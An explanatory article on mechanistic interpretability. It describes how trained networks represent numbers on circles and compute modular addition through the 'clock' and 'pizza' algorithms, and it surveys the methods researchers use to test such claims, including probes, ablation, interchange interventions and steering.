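# How trained neural networks solve discrete tasks with continuous geometry: circles, discs and magnitudes

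## How can a network hold numbers and words as points in space?

Neural networks compute with numbers that can vary continuously, and training adjusts the networks in small steps. Many of the tasks they are trained on, however, are discrete, meaning that the inputs and answers are symbols from a fixed set. Clock arithmetic is a standard example. A meeting that starts at 10 and lasts 3 hours ends at 1, so a network for this task receives a symbol for 10 and a symbol for 3 and has to pick the symbol for 1. The input doesn't show that 10 is larger than 3 or that 12 is next to 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, which uses the meeting example, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on the same kind of sum with 59 numbers instead of 12, and found that the numbers lay on a circle inside those networks.

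The training data gave no hint of a circle. Power, Burda and colleagues, who had earlier seen circular patterns in the weights of such networks, note in *Grokking* (2022) that the numbers arrive as "unrelated abstract symbols", so a network can learn only from the table of which pairs give which result. It therefore can't tell multiplication of the numbers 1 to 4 modulo 5 (multiply, divide by 5, keep the remainder) from addition of the numbers 0 to 3 modulo 4. Each of the numbers 1 to 4 is a power of 2 modulo 5: 1 = 2⁰, 2 = 2¹, 4 = 2², and 3 = 2³, since 8 leaves remainder 3. Multiplying two of them adds the exponents, with 4 wrapping round to 0, so the multiplication table is an addition table with the labels changed. Any shape the network learns must come from the pattern of the table and the way training works.

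### Tokens, embeddings and activations

A token is the smallest unit of a network's input. In the small arithmetic networks it is a whole number, and in a language model it is a word or a piece of a word. The network receives each token only as an index. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studies a network that adds numbers modulo 113. Each number enters this network as a list of 113 entries, all zero except for a 1 in the number's own place. Any two of these lists are equally far apart. The network's first step replaces the list with the number's *embedding*, a list of 128 values learned in training.

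A list of 128 values fixes a point in a space of 128 dimensions, just as two values fix a point on a map. Distances and angles work there as they do on paper, so we can ask which numbers lie close together and whether they form a shape. We can ask the same about later stages of the network, because an *activation*, the list of values that the network holds at one stage of its computation, is also a point in a space.

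A transformer, the design behind current language models, uses two kinds of operation to turn the embedded points into an answer. An attention layer copies information from one position in the input to another, in amounts that the network computes from the tokens. Because those amounts depend on the input, attention can multiply one input-dependent quantity by another, which a plain weighted sum cannot do. The other operation, in these small networks, is the ReLU unit, which leaves a positive value unchanged and turns a negative value into zero. Without some nonlinear step like this, a stack of ordinary layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum.

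In the network of Nanda and colleagues, 512 ReLU units follow the attention layer, and a final table of weights turns their output into *logits*, one score for each of the 113 possible answers. The network predicts the answer with the highest score. If x is the activation after attention, then logits ≈ W · ReLU(V · x), where V and W are tables of learned weights.

Researchers can't plot 128 dimensions directly, so they use principal component analysis. This method finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. Plotting the points along the first two directions gives a two-dimensional picture that keeps as much of the variation as possible. The circle in *The Clock and the Pizza* appears in this kind of plot, and the third and fourth directions often show another circle. Circles are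 common but not universal. When Zhong and colleagues trained many one-layer networks with varied settings, 34 percent of those that solved the task passed a strict test for circular embeddings. Others had numbers along a line or on stranger curves.

### Modular addition and frequency

Modular addition means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number p, the modulus. With p = 113, 55 + 71 = 126, which leaves a remainder of 13. The numbers 0 to p − 1 under this operation form the cyclic group ℤₚ. It is a *group* because adding two of its numbers always gives another number in the set, the placement of brackets in a longer sum doesn't affect the result, adding 0 changes nothing, and every number has an opposite that brings the sum to 0 (modulo 12, the opposite of 3 is 9). It is *cyclic* because repeatedly adding 1 reaches every number and then returns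 to the start.

The obvious way to draw ℤₚ is as a clock face with p hours. Trained networks mostly use a variant, in which consecutive numbers sit several places apart. The whole number k that fixes the spacing is the *frequency*, and the number t sits at the angle 2πkt/p, which gives it the coordinates

(cos(2πkt/p), sin(2πkt/p)).

One circle that Zhong and colleagues found in a network with p = 59 has k = 17. The number 1 therefore sits 17 places round from 0, a little over a quarter turn, and 2 sits 34 places round. The next number after 0 is 7, because 17 × 7 = 119, which is two full turns of 59 places plus one place. The order round the circle is 0, 7, 14, 21 and on to 56, then 4, 11, 18 and so on. Every number appears exactly once because 59 is prime.

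The circle with k = 17 separates 0 from 7 poorly. Networks generally hold several circles at once, and this network also had circles with k = 3 and k = 44. On those, 7 sits 21 places and 13 places away from 0, so two numbers that are hard to tell apart on one circle can be easy to tell apart on another. A pair of coordinates that varies as the cosine and sine of a number at one frequency is called a *Fourier feature*, after Fourier analysis, the mathematics of breaking a signal into waves.

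Why circles should suit this task at all comes down to one line of algebra, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets out. Write the point for x as a complex number, χₖ(x) = exp(2πikx/p). Then

χₖ(x + c) = χₖ(c) · χₖ(x).

Adding c to a number rotates its point around the circle by an angle that depends only on c. Rotation can therefore produce all 12,769 entries of the addition table modulo 113 without memorizing them. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes trained networks as converting addition into rotation, which is the idea behind the clock algorithm. The algebra shows only that such a solution exists, and a network could place numbers on a circle but use the circle differently.

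### Testing whether a network uses a shape

A circle in a plot shows where points lie, but the network may not use that circle to compute its answer. The circle may be left over from an earlier stage of training, serve another purpose, or partly reflect the method used to find it. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) ask whether structure in representations implies structure in computation, and their example suggests that it doesn't have to. The language model Llama-3.1-8B holds the months in a circle. Yet when asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, much as it would for an ordinary sum, and only then converts 14 to February. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) applies a similar standard to modular addition proper, where finding periodic patterns somewhere in the network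 is not enough without also finding the stage at which the network combines the two inputs.

The mildest test is the *probe*, a small separate model that researchers train to read some property off the activations. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activation's values plus a constant. Reading a position on a circle takes two linear probes, one for the cosine and one for the sine. A probe can fail even when the activations contain the information, because it was trained to read that information in the wrong terms. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained on move records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for "black disc" and "white disc" reached 62 to 75 percent accuracy, while probes for "my disc" and "your disc" reached 99 percent.

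Probes can also succeed for uninteresting reasons. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, applied principal component analysis to the directions that the Othello probes had found and got a picture resembling the board, with its rows and columns. But they add that earlier researchers had seen a weaker, more jumbled version of the same picture with probes trained on random projections of the moves, without any trained network, so some of the grid may come from the probing. Even a clean probe result shows only that an outside observer can extract the information, not whether the network does.

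*Ablation* gets closer to that. Researchers delete a component and measure the change in the network's *loss*, the error that training reduces. In the modulo-113 network, Nanda and colleagues found six frequencies of noticeable size in the embedding, but only five appeared to matter later in the network. Deleting any one of the five from the logits raised the loss considerably. Deleting any other frequency did no harm, and deleting everything except the five lowered the loss by 70 percent. So the network appeared not to use one of the six circles in its embedding. Zhong and colleagues also found six visible circles in one of their networks. Three of them gave 99.7 percent accuracy without the others, while the other three gave only 16.7 percent. They conjecture that the weaker circles helped early in training and that the network later stopped using them.

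What ablation does not reveal is what a component stands for. A network may break because it lost the number 7, or because it lost something that every calculation happens to need. The *interchange intervention* is more specific. One runs the network on two inputs, replaces part of the activation from one run with the corresponding part from the other, and checks whether the answer changes in the way that one's hypothesis predicts. Suppose the hypothesis is that a certain part of Llama's activation holds the starting month. Feucht and colleagues take the prompt "two months after April" and give that part the value it has in "six months after October". If the hypothesis is right, the model should now answer December, two months after October, and neither June nor April. In symbols, the new activation is

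h = hₒ + R(Rᵀh_c − Rᵀhₒ),

where hₒ comes from the original prompt, h_c comes from the other one, and the columns of R are directions that span the part in question. The formula removes the old value along those directions, inserts the new one and leaves everything else alone. The score is the share of swaps that give the predicted answer. A high score is hard to explain away, although the researchers choose R by a search for directions that make the swaps work, so the test has to include prompts that played no role in the search.

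*Steering* needs no second input. Researchers shift the activation by a chosen amount and observe the output. Beckmann and Queloz describe the best-known demonstration, in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic forced a direction associated with the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its normal maximum in the model Claude 3 Sonnet. When asked about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge. Feucht and colleagues steer with circles. For "four months after March", the internal sum is 7, and they move the points on the relevant circles to where 6 would put them, which should change the answer from July to June. On average the answers shifted towards the chosen targets, but the researchers had to stretch the circles to ten times their natural radius. They take this as a sign that the circles alone may not fully override the rest of the computation. The stretching also created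 activations that the model would hardly produce by itself, so a steering result is better evidence that a direction *can* change the output than that it normally does.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Much of this toolkit assumes the *linear representation hypothesis*, which holds that networks encode concepts as directions in activation space, and that the further an activation extends along a direction, the more strongly the concept is present. The hypothesis generalizes an observation about word vectors. In many models that turn words into vectors, the step from "king" to "queen" is roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman", as if there were one direction for gender. Lee and colleagues counted 612 papers that use the term "linear representation hypothesis" up to December 2025, 447 of them from that year.

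They also adopt a distinction, which they credit to Smith in 2024, between a strong version, which says that *all* the features a network uses are linear directions, and a weak version, which says that *some* are. A circle seems to conflict with the strong version because the angle identifies the day, and a point twice as far from the centre in Tuesday's direction is not twice as much Tuesday. Lee and colleagues list the circle of weekdays as a counterexample, along with the "onion" memory of certain recurrent networks, in which each position in a sequence has its own magnitude. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls a demanding form of the strong claim "almost certainly false" for transformer language models, but grants that directions approximate some features well enough to be useful. Lee and colleagues complain that the weak version is so loose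 that hardly anything could refute it.

In the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis discussed here, each feature has its own direction and networks use no other encoding. Whether a circle refutes this depends on what "linear" means, and the literature uses the term inconsistently. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the hypothesis "is not a single claim", and distinguishes being able to read a feature with a linear probe from being able to change it by adding a vector. In the modulo-113 network, numbers lie on circles, yet the cosine and the sine of the sum each have their own direction in the ReLU layer, and linear readouts recover them with over 90 percent of the variance explained. Whether that counts as linear depends on whether one treats the coordinates or the numbers as the features. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*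 (2026) adds that a circle of months can arise when a network compresses features that are themselves one-dimensional and linear, in which case the circle by itself would refute very little.

These definitions don't determine what kind of computation a network performs when it uses circles to do discrete sums. On the geometric reading, the computation is fundamentally geometric, and describing it in terms of symbols is at best approximate. On the realization reading, the network does compute with symbols, which are realized in points and angles as letters are in ink.

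## How does the clock algorithm add numbers by adding angles?

The clock algorithm turns two numbers into angles, adds the angles and converts the total back into a number. Nanda and colleagues found it in their network for addition modulo 113 and called it Fourier multiplication. Zhong and colleagues gave it the shorter name and point out that anyone who can read a clock already knows the method.

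On a 12-hour clock face, each hour takes up 360/12 = 30 degrees, so 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. Adding the angles gives 390 degrees, which is a full turn plus 30 degrees. The number at 30 degrees is 1, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. There is no need to check whether the total has passed 12 and subtract 12, because a full turn leads back to the same place.

Adding angles is harder for a network because it holds coordinates rather than angles. The number 10 is the point (cos 300°, sin 300°) = (0.5, −0.866), and 3 is the point (0, 1). Adding their coordinates gives (0.5, 0.134), which lies inside the circle at 15 degrees instead of on it at 30. (The pizza algorithm works with points of this kind.) The network has to multiply coordinates to get the point on the circle at 30 degrees.

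### From two tokens to one answer

Write w for 2πk/p, so that the embedding supplies the points (cos wa, sin wa) and (cos wb, sin wb) for the inputs a and b. The network then combines them by the angle-addition formulas of school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) · cos(wb) − sin(wa) · sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) · cos(wb) + cos(wa) · sin(wb)

For 10 and 3, the cosine is 0.5 · 0 − (−0.866) · 1 = 0.866 and the sine is −0.866 · 0 + 0.5 · 1 = 0.5, which gives the point at 30 degrees. A plain weighted sum of the two embeddings can't compute these values, because each product in the formulas has one factor from a and one from b.

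What remains is to compare the new point with every possible answer c. The score for c is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) · cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) · sin(wc)

The score is 1 when c is the right answer and falls as c moves away round the circle in either direction. In the clock example, the right answer, 1, scores 1, its neighbours 12 and 2 score 0.866, and 7, on the far side, scores −1. Because cos(wc) and sin(wc) don't depend on the input, the network can store them as fixed numbers in its last table of weights. It can then compute each score as a weighted sum, without another round of multiplying input-dependent values together.

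Once the tokens have become points, choosing the c with the highest score is the only discrete step. The coordinates, products and scores vary continuously, so a slightly wrong coordinate gives slightly wrong scores. These errors don't change the answer as long as the correct c still has the highest score. Training uses the *softmax*, a smooth function that turns the scores into probabilities, instead of this discrete choice, so the loss is higher when the right answer wins only narrowly.

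Where does the multiplication happen? In the network of Nanda and colleagues, part of it happens in attention. The layer has four *heads*, units that each copy information from the two number positions in shares that add up to almost exactly 1. If A is the share for a, a head outputs A · v(a) + (1 − A) · v(b), where v is whatever it copies. The researchers found that A closely follows

A ≈ 0.5 + α(cos wa − cos wb) + β(sin wa − sin wb),

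with constants α and β and one frequency for each head. The formula explains between 97.9 and 99.1 percent of the variation in A. To see what this does, suppose that β is 0 and that the head copies sines. Its output is then

½(sin wa + sin wb) + α(cos wa − cos wb)(sin wa − sin wb).

Multiplying out the brackets gives a multiple of the sine of the sum, −α · sin(w(a + b)), plus terms that depend on a alone or b alone. Later weights can reverse the minus sign.

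Only two of the four heads work like this, one at k = 35 and one at k = 52. The other two have opposite patterns that nearly cancel, so together they just amplify the embeddings and pass them on. But the network uses five frequencies, so the products for the other three must arise in the ReLU layer. The trigonometry above doesn't explain how a ReLU unit would produce them.

### Why one circle is not enough

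On a single circle with 59 numbers, the correct answer scores 1 and the next-highest score is cos(2π/59), so the gap is 1 − cos(2π/59), or about 0.006. This gap is the same for every frequency k, because every circle has the same 59 equally spaced positions and changing k only changes which numbers are adjacent.

In exact arithmetic, a gap of 0.006 would be enough. But the softmax makes the ratio of two probabilities depend exponentially on the difference between their logits. To make the right answer 100 times as probable as the next most probable one, the logits have to differ by ln 100, about 4.6, so the network would have to multiply its scores by roughly 800. That takes large weights, but training usually includes *weight decay*, which steadily shrinks all weights towards zero.

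Adding the scores from several circles is a cheaper way to widen the gap. Take the frequencies 3, 17 and 44 again. (They come from a network that Zhong and colleagues class as a pizza, so this is a calculation about the clock formula, not a measurement of a clock network.) An answer that is off by d scores

cos(2π · 3d/59) + cos(2π · 17d/59) + cos(2π · 44d/59).

On each circle, two wrong answers are right next to the correct one. For k = 3 they are off by 20 in either direction, because 3 × 20 = 60 is one place more than a full turn of 59 places. For k = 17 they are off by 7, and for k = 44 by 4.

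| Answer off by | Score on k = 3 | Score on k = 17 | Score on k = 44 | Total | Gap to the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | – |
| 4 | 0.289 | 0.575 | 0.994 | 1.86 | 1.14 |
| 7 | −0.618 | 0.994 | 0.185 | 0.56 | 2.44 |
| 20 | 0.994 | 0.080 | 0.862 | 1.94 | 1.06 |

The answer off by 7 scores close to the right answer on the circle with k = 17, but its total over the three circles is far lower. The highest-scoring wrong answer is off by 20, and its total is 1.06 below the right answer's. Every other wrong answer is at least 1.14 below. Three circles also triple the top score, so the fair comparison is with one circle whose scores are multiplied by three, which has a gap of 0.017. Combining three different circles makes the gap more than 60 times larger than that. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes the circles as rotating at different speeds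 and all lining up only at the right answer.

One can push this to the limit and use all 29 distinct frequencies that exist modulo 59. The right answer then scores 29, and the cosines for every wrong answer add up to exactly −½, so there is no nearest rival any more. Earlier theoretical work had shown that using every frequency gives the largest possible margin. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, ask how far a network can get with fewer. They draw m frequencies at random for a modulus n and prove that the right answer beats *every* wrong one by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, whenever

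m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

With ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, four frequencies are enough for n = 59 and n = 113, and twelve are enough for a modulus of a million. The guarantee is loose (with four frequencies, it ensures a gap of only 0.4), but it explains why a few circles are enough, because the number needed grows with the logarithm of the modulus.

Trained networks seem to behave accordingly. McCracken and colleagues counted frequencies across many moduli and found that logarithmic curves fit the counts very well. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (2024), Yip, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 networks on addition modulo 59, and most had three to five main frequencies. McCracken and colleagues also found networks with a single frequency, but only rarely and at the edge of the range of training settings they searched.

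### The evidence from the modulo-113 network

Nanda and colleagues gave their network a, b and an equals sign as input, and read its answer at the equals sign. They trained it on 30 percent of the possible pairs of a and b, about 3,800 sums, and tested it on the rest. The trained network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

Some of the evidence that the network uses the clock algorithm is in its weights. The table of weights from the 512 ReLU units to the 113 logits has nearly 58,000 entries. If the network scores answers as the clock algorithm does, the table can be built from only ten patterns, a cosine and a sine wave across the possible answers for each of the five frequencies. Those ten patterns reproduced the table with an error below 0.55 percent of its overall size.

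For 433 of the 512 ReLU units, a formula built from sines and cosines of a single frequency, with at most two multiplied together, also explained over 85 percent of the variation in activations. The researchers fitted the logits with a sum of five terms of the form cos(w(a + b − c)), one for each frequency. With five fitted coefficients, this sum explained 95 percent of the variation across all 113³ (about 1.4 million) logits.

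A formula that fits well could still omit something essential to the network's performance, so the team also replaced parts of the network with the formulas. Replacing the 433 units with their formulas raised the loss by 3 percent and left the accuracy unchanged. Replacing the logits with the fitted sum lowered the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the 5 percent of variation that the clock formula misses was apparently making the network's predictions slightly worse.

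These percentages are weak evidence, because the loss was already tiny and the accuracy had little room to change. The researchers got stronger evidence when they removed the ten cosine and sine directions from the ReLU layer's output and kept everything else. The loss rose to 5.27, which is higher than the 4.73 of a network that gives all 113 answers equal probability.

The finding held in other training runs. Four more networks with different random starting weights each used three or four frequencies, though the frequencies differed between networks. The researchers also varied the modulus, the number of layers and the share of pairs used for training. They report that every network that was trained with weight decay and learned to generalize used some version of the algorithm. The fit was looser for some networks, such as one trained on 80 percent of the pairs. It had only two main frequencies,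 and the sum of cosines explained just 64 percent of the variation in its logits.

An orderly circuit can also look disordered if one labels the numbers the wrong way before looking for waves. Researchers who had trained transformers on modular *multiplication* reported "all frequencies" with no clear pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) relabels each number by its exponent, the trick that turned multiplication modulo 5 into addition modulo 4, and analyses a multiplying transformer using these labels.

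### How the circuit forms before test accuracy jumps

The modulo-113 network learned its training pairs quickly but for a long time got almost all other pairs wrong. After around 10,000 *epochs*, or passes through the training data, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 percent. Power and colleagues had named this delayed jump *grokking*, after a science-fiction word for deep understanding. According to Beckmann and Queloz, a researcher discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before going on vacation.

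Nanda and colleagues could check whether the network learns the rule as suddenly as it appears to, because they knew which five frequencies the finished network used and could look for them in earlier versions. For the *restricted loss*, they kept only those five frequencies in the logits, which shows how well the circles would do by themselves. For the *excluded loss*, they removed the five frequencies and measured the error on the training pairs. Memorized answers should be spread across many frequencies and survive the removal, so a rising excluded loss means that the network has come to depend on the circles even for sums it had already memorized.

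During the first 1,400 epochs, the excluded loss fell with the training loss, as expected from pure memorization. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, the ordinary training and test losses stayed roughly flat, but the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall. The clock circuit was forming, although this was not visible in the accuracy curves. The test loss plunged only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, while the weights shrank sharply.

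Interference from memorized material could explain the delay. On an unseen pair, this material adds noise to the logits, which can obscure the output of a circuit that already works. Consistent with this, the network did better on unseen pairs during training when the researchers kept only the five key frequencies. If so, accuracy jumps more because the noise is removed than because the network has just learned the method.

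Weight decay seems to drive both the building and the clearing out. A memorizing solution needs more weight for every extra training pair, while the clock costs the same however many pairs there are. With enough pairs the clock is the cheaper way to get the same answers. The experiments mostly agree with this account:

- Without weight decay or some other form of regularization, the networks never grokked.
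- With 60 percent of the pairs or more, they generalized at once, and with 20 percent or less they didn't generalize within 40,000 epochs.
- Modulo 53, where there are fewer pairs to memorize, the original weight decay wasn't enough, and the networks grokked only when the researchers made it five times as strong.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, credits Varma and colleagues with using this competition to make predictions that experiments then confirmed. One prediction was "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalized returns to memorizing when training continues on too few examples.

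Memorization may be less separate from the circles than the three phases suggest. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* studies a simpler network without attention and also divides grokking into three stages. In that network, however, frequencies already compete inside each unit during memorization, and weight decay later prunes what is left over. Computing the measures of Nanda and colleagues requires knowing the final frequencies, and the team could not predict when the jump would come.

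### Doubts about the clock description

Later work disputes how closely trained networks match the clock. Even a network that Zhong and colleagues classify as a clock departs from the formula. This network has ordinary attention, and it still gets every sum right when they keep only its three most prominent circles. The formula predicts that the right answer's logit is the same for every a and b, but when they isolated single circles, that logit varied with a + b. They conjecture that the network adds the angles almost perfectly and is less exact when it scores the answers. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) goes much further and argues that the clock doesn't occur in the first layer of trained networks at all.

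Yip and colleagues raise a different objection, that the original analysis describes what enters and leaves the ReLU layer without explaining how the layer turns one into the other. This gap matters because the logits are a poor guide to the mechanism. They examined a network whose attention is constant and so can't multiply its inputs, and which by their account uses the pizza algorithm. The clock formula still explained 98 percent of the variation in that network's logits, while the pizza formula explained only 86 percent.

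## How does the pizza algorithm add without multiplying?

Averaging the coordinates of two points on a circle gives a point inside the circle. The pizza algorithm reads the answer from this midpoint, which the clock algorithm doesn't use. Zhong and colleagues discovered the pizza algorithm in networks with constant attention, where the attention layer copies from both inputs in fixed proportions, whatever the inputs are. Such a layer can't multiply one embedding by the other. In effect it adds them, so the ReLU units have to work with the sum of the two points, which is twice their midpoint.

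For 10 + 3 on a 12-hour clock face, the two points are (0.5, −0.866) and (0, 1), and their midpoint is about (0.25, 0.067). The midpoint lies at 15 degrees, 0.26 from the centre. The right answer, 1, is at 30 degrees, exactly twice the midpoint's angle.

The same trick works for other sums because of two formulas from school trigonometry:

cos x + cos y = 2 · cos((x − y)/2) · cos((x + y)/2)

sin x + sin y = 2 · cos((x − y)/2) · sin((x + y)/2)

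Put wa and wb for x and y, where w is again 2πk/p, and halve both lines:

midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The second part is a point on the circle at half the angle of the sum. The factor in front moves this point towards the centre and, if the factor is negative, through the centre to the other side. For 10 and 3, half the angle is 390/2 = 195 degrees and the factor is −0.26, so the midpoint is at 15 degrees instead of 195. The midpoint's angle can therefore differ from half the angle of the sum by a half turn. Doubling the angle removes this difference, because two half turns make a full turn. Twice 15 is 30, and twice 195 is 390, which is the same angle as 30.

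All pairs that add up to 1 have their midpoints on the same line through the centre. The midpoint of 5 and 8 lies at 195 degrees, 0.71 from the centre, and the midpoint of 6 and 7 lies further out in the same direction. Each answer has its own line, and the points closer to that line than to any other form two opposite wedges. The 12 answers therefore give 24 wedges, arranged like the slices of a pizza.

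### Doubling the angle with absolute values

The standard double-angle formula, cos 2t = cos² t − sin² t, requires multiplication to compute the squares. Zhong and colleagues point out that |cos t| − |sin t| is a good substitute. It differs from cos 2t by at most 0.17, and ReLU units can compute it because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

For the midpoint of 10 and 3, this gives a new point whose first coordinate is 0.25 − 0.067 = 0.183. Turning the midpoint back by 45 degrees and repeating the calculation gives the second coordinate, 0.095. The new point is at 27.4 degrees instead of 30, but 1 is still the nearest answer. As in the clock algorithm, the network then scores each answer by comparing the new point with the answer's position on the circle. The scores are 0.206 for 1, 0.183 for 12 and 0.173 for 2.

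Without the approximation error, the score for an answer c would be

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The first factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre, which depends on how far apart a and b are. The second is the clock's formula. Zhong and colleagues prove that no choice of weights can remove the first factor, because any weighted sum of the two inputs' cosines and sines that treats a and b alike contains cos(w(a − b)/2). They therefore identify the pizza algorithm by the pattern in the logits, since networks can double the angle in many different ways.

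### Opposite points

The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other on the clock face, so their midpoint is the centre, (0, 0). The same is true of 2 and 8, and of 3 and 9. These pairs have different sums (8, 10 and 12), but they share a midpoint, so no later computation on that midpoint can distinguish them.

Modulo 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite because 59 is odd. The worst pairs are 29 places apart, and their midpoint is 0.027 from the centre. Its direction can still be recovered in exact arithmetic, but a tiny error can change the answer. On one circle, the gap between the right answer's score and its neighbours' scores is only about 0.00015, compared with an already small 0.006 for the clock algorithm.

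Other circles help because two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on the next. The network that Zhong and colleagues examined most closely had its main circles at k = 3, 17 and 44. For each circle, one can work out which difference between a and b causes the most trouble, and how far from the centre the midpoint lies on all three:

| Difference between a and b | Distance on k = 3 | Distance on k = 17 | Distance on k = 44 |
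|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| 26 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.34 |

If two numbers differ by 10 and the network adds up the ideal scores from all three circles, the right answer leads by 0.16, about a thousand times its lead on k = 3 alone. That is still much smaller than the lead of 1.06 that a clock gets with the same circles.

The trained network behaved much like this. When the researchers kept only one circle in its embedding, it got 32.8 percent of the sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero for certain differences between a and b. With three circles, it got 91.4 percent right.

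It also had three weaker circles, at twice the frequencies of the main ones, and these repair the fault in a neat way. Doubling the frequency on the clock face moves 1 to 60 degrees and 7 to 420 degrees, which is 60 degrees again. The two opposite points now coincide, so their midpoint is as far from the centre as it can be. It lies directly opposite the right answer, 8, which is at 240 degrees on the original face. Similarly, 2 and 8 both move to 120 degrees, opposite 10. The network only has to reverse the sign, and this time it doesn't even need to double the angle. In general, the extra circle contributes

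−cos(w(a − b)) · cos(w(a + b − c)),

which favours the right answer most strongly when a and b are opposite on the main circle. Zhong and colleagues call these circles "accompanying pizzas". Their formula explained over 97 percent of the variation in the logits when the researchers kept just one such circle.

By the end of training, the network hardly needed the accompanying circles, since it was 99.7 percent accurate without them. (This is higher than the 91.4 percent above, apparently because the rest of the embedding stayed in place this time.) In another constant-attention network, 600 epochs into training, removing an accompanying circle lowered accuracy from 99.7 to 97.9 percent. This modest drop fits the paper's conjecture that these circles matter more early in training.

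### Telling a pizza from a clock

Zhong and colleagues compared two networks of the same size, trained on 80 percent of the pairs modulo 59. Model A had constant attention and Model B had ordinary, learned attention. (One sentence in the paper swaps the labels, but Model A is the pizza.)

Their first measure, *gradient symmetricity*, compares how a logit responds to small changes in the embedding of a and in the embedding of b. In the clock algorithm the responses differ, because the effect of changing one embedding depends on the other. In the pizza algorithm they are the same, because only the sum of the embeddings matters. The average similarity over 100 random choices of a, b and c was 99.37 percent for Model A and 33.36 percent for Model B. The result for Model A rules out the clock formula but doesn't establish the pizza algorithm, because any network that adds its embeddings first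 would score close to 100 percent.

Their other measure looks for the pizza's dependence on a − b. *Distance irrelevance* takes the logit of the right answer for every pair and computes

(average spread among pairs with the same a − b) / (spread among all pairs),

where spread means standard deviation. It is near 0 if the difference between a and b largely determines the logit, and near 1 if the difference hardly matters. Model A scored 0.17 and Model B 0.85. An ideal clock would have no score at all, since its correct logit never varies and the formula would divide zero by zero. So the 0.85 describes the irregularities of an imperfect clock, and I would put less weight on it than on the 0.17 if the two formulas had not also been compared directly.

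To compare the two formulas directly, Zhong and colleagues kept one circle at a time in Model A's embedding and checked both formulas against all 205,379 logits. The pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variation on each of the three main circles, and the clock formula about 75 percent.

### Attention strength and width

To see when each algorithm appears, the researchers trained many networks between the two extremes. They mixed ordinary attention with constant attention in proportions set by an *attention rate* α:

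attention used = α · (learned attention) + (1 − α) · (constant attention)

Model A corresponds to α = 0 and Model B to α = 1. One-layer networks with circular embeddings mostly learned pizzas at low attention rates and clocks at high ones. In wider networks, clocks took over at a higher attention rate. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width benefits the ordinary layers more than attention, because each attention head still multiplies by a single number regardless of width.

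This trend implied that a very wide network might learn the pizza algorithm even with full attention. After several attempts, training with a width of 1,024 instead of the usual 128 produced a network with a distance irrelevance of 0.156 and a gradient symmetricity of 99.5 percent. So learned attention makes multiplication possible, but a network doesn't have to multiply. In one network with full attention, a pizza-like pattern appeared early in training and then gradually faded.

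Some networks fell between the clock and pizza types, perhaps because some of their circles worked as clocks and others as pizzas. The comparison also leaves out the many networks without circular embeddings. Only 6 to 12 percent of networks with two to four layers passed the test for circles.

### How a layer of ReLU units computes an integral

The recipe with absolute values shows that ReLU units *can* double an angle, but trained networks use more units and less tidy weights. In one network, Zhong and colleagues traced 44 units that served a single circle and confirmed by calculation that their combined output closely followed a cosine of twice the angle. They did not explain why so many different weights combine to produce this result.

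Yip and colleagues found the pattern in a constant-attention network with 512 ReLU units and the main frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22. Most units respond to one frequency, and each has its own *phase*, a fixed angle φ that shifts its wave. Leaving aside its overall strength, a unit computes

ReLU[cos(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)].

This measures how far the midpoint extends in one direction, with negative values set to zero. The unit then adds its output to the logit of each answer c with a weight proportional to cos(wc + 2φ). The output phase is twice the input phase, and the units' phases are spread fairly evenly round the circle, about 3 degrees apart on average.

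With evenly spread phases, adding up the units is like estimating the area under a curve with narrow rectangles. Each unit supplies one rectangle, whose height is the value of the curve at that unit's phase. Apart from the factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, the area is

∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ · cos(w(a + b − c)),

where φ runs from −π to π. The right-hand side is the clock's score again, times a constant.

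The doubling comes from the ReLU. A cosine wave contains only one frequency, but cutting off its negative half adds others, including one at twice the original. The output weights, with their doubled phases, pick out that frequency, and the others cancel in the integral over the full circle. If cos(w(a − b)/2) is negative, the ReLU cuts off the other half of the wave, but the integral stays the same, so the layer removes the half-turn ambiguity of the midpoint.

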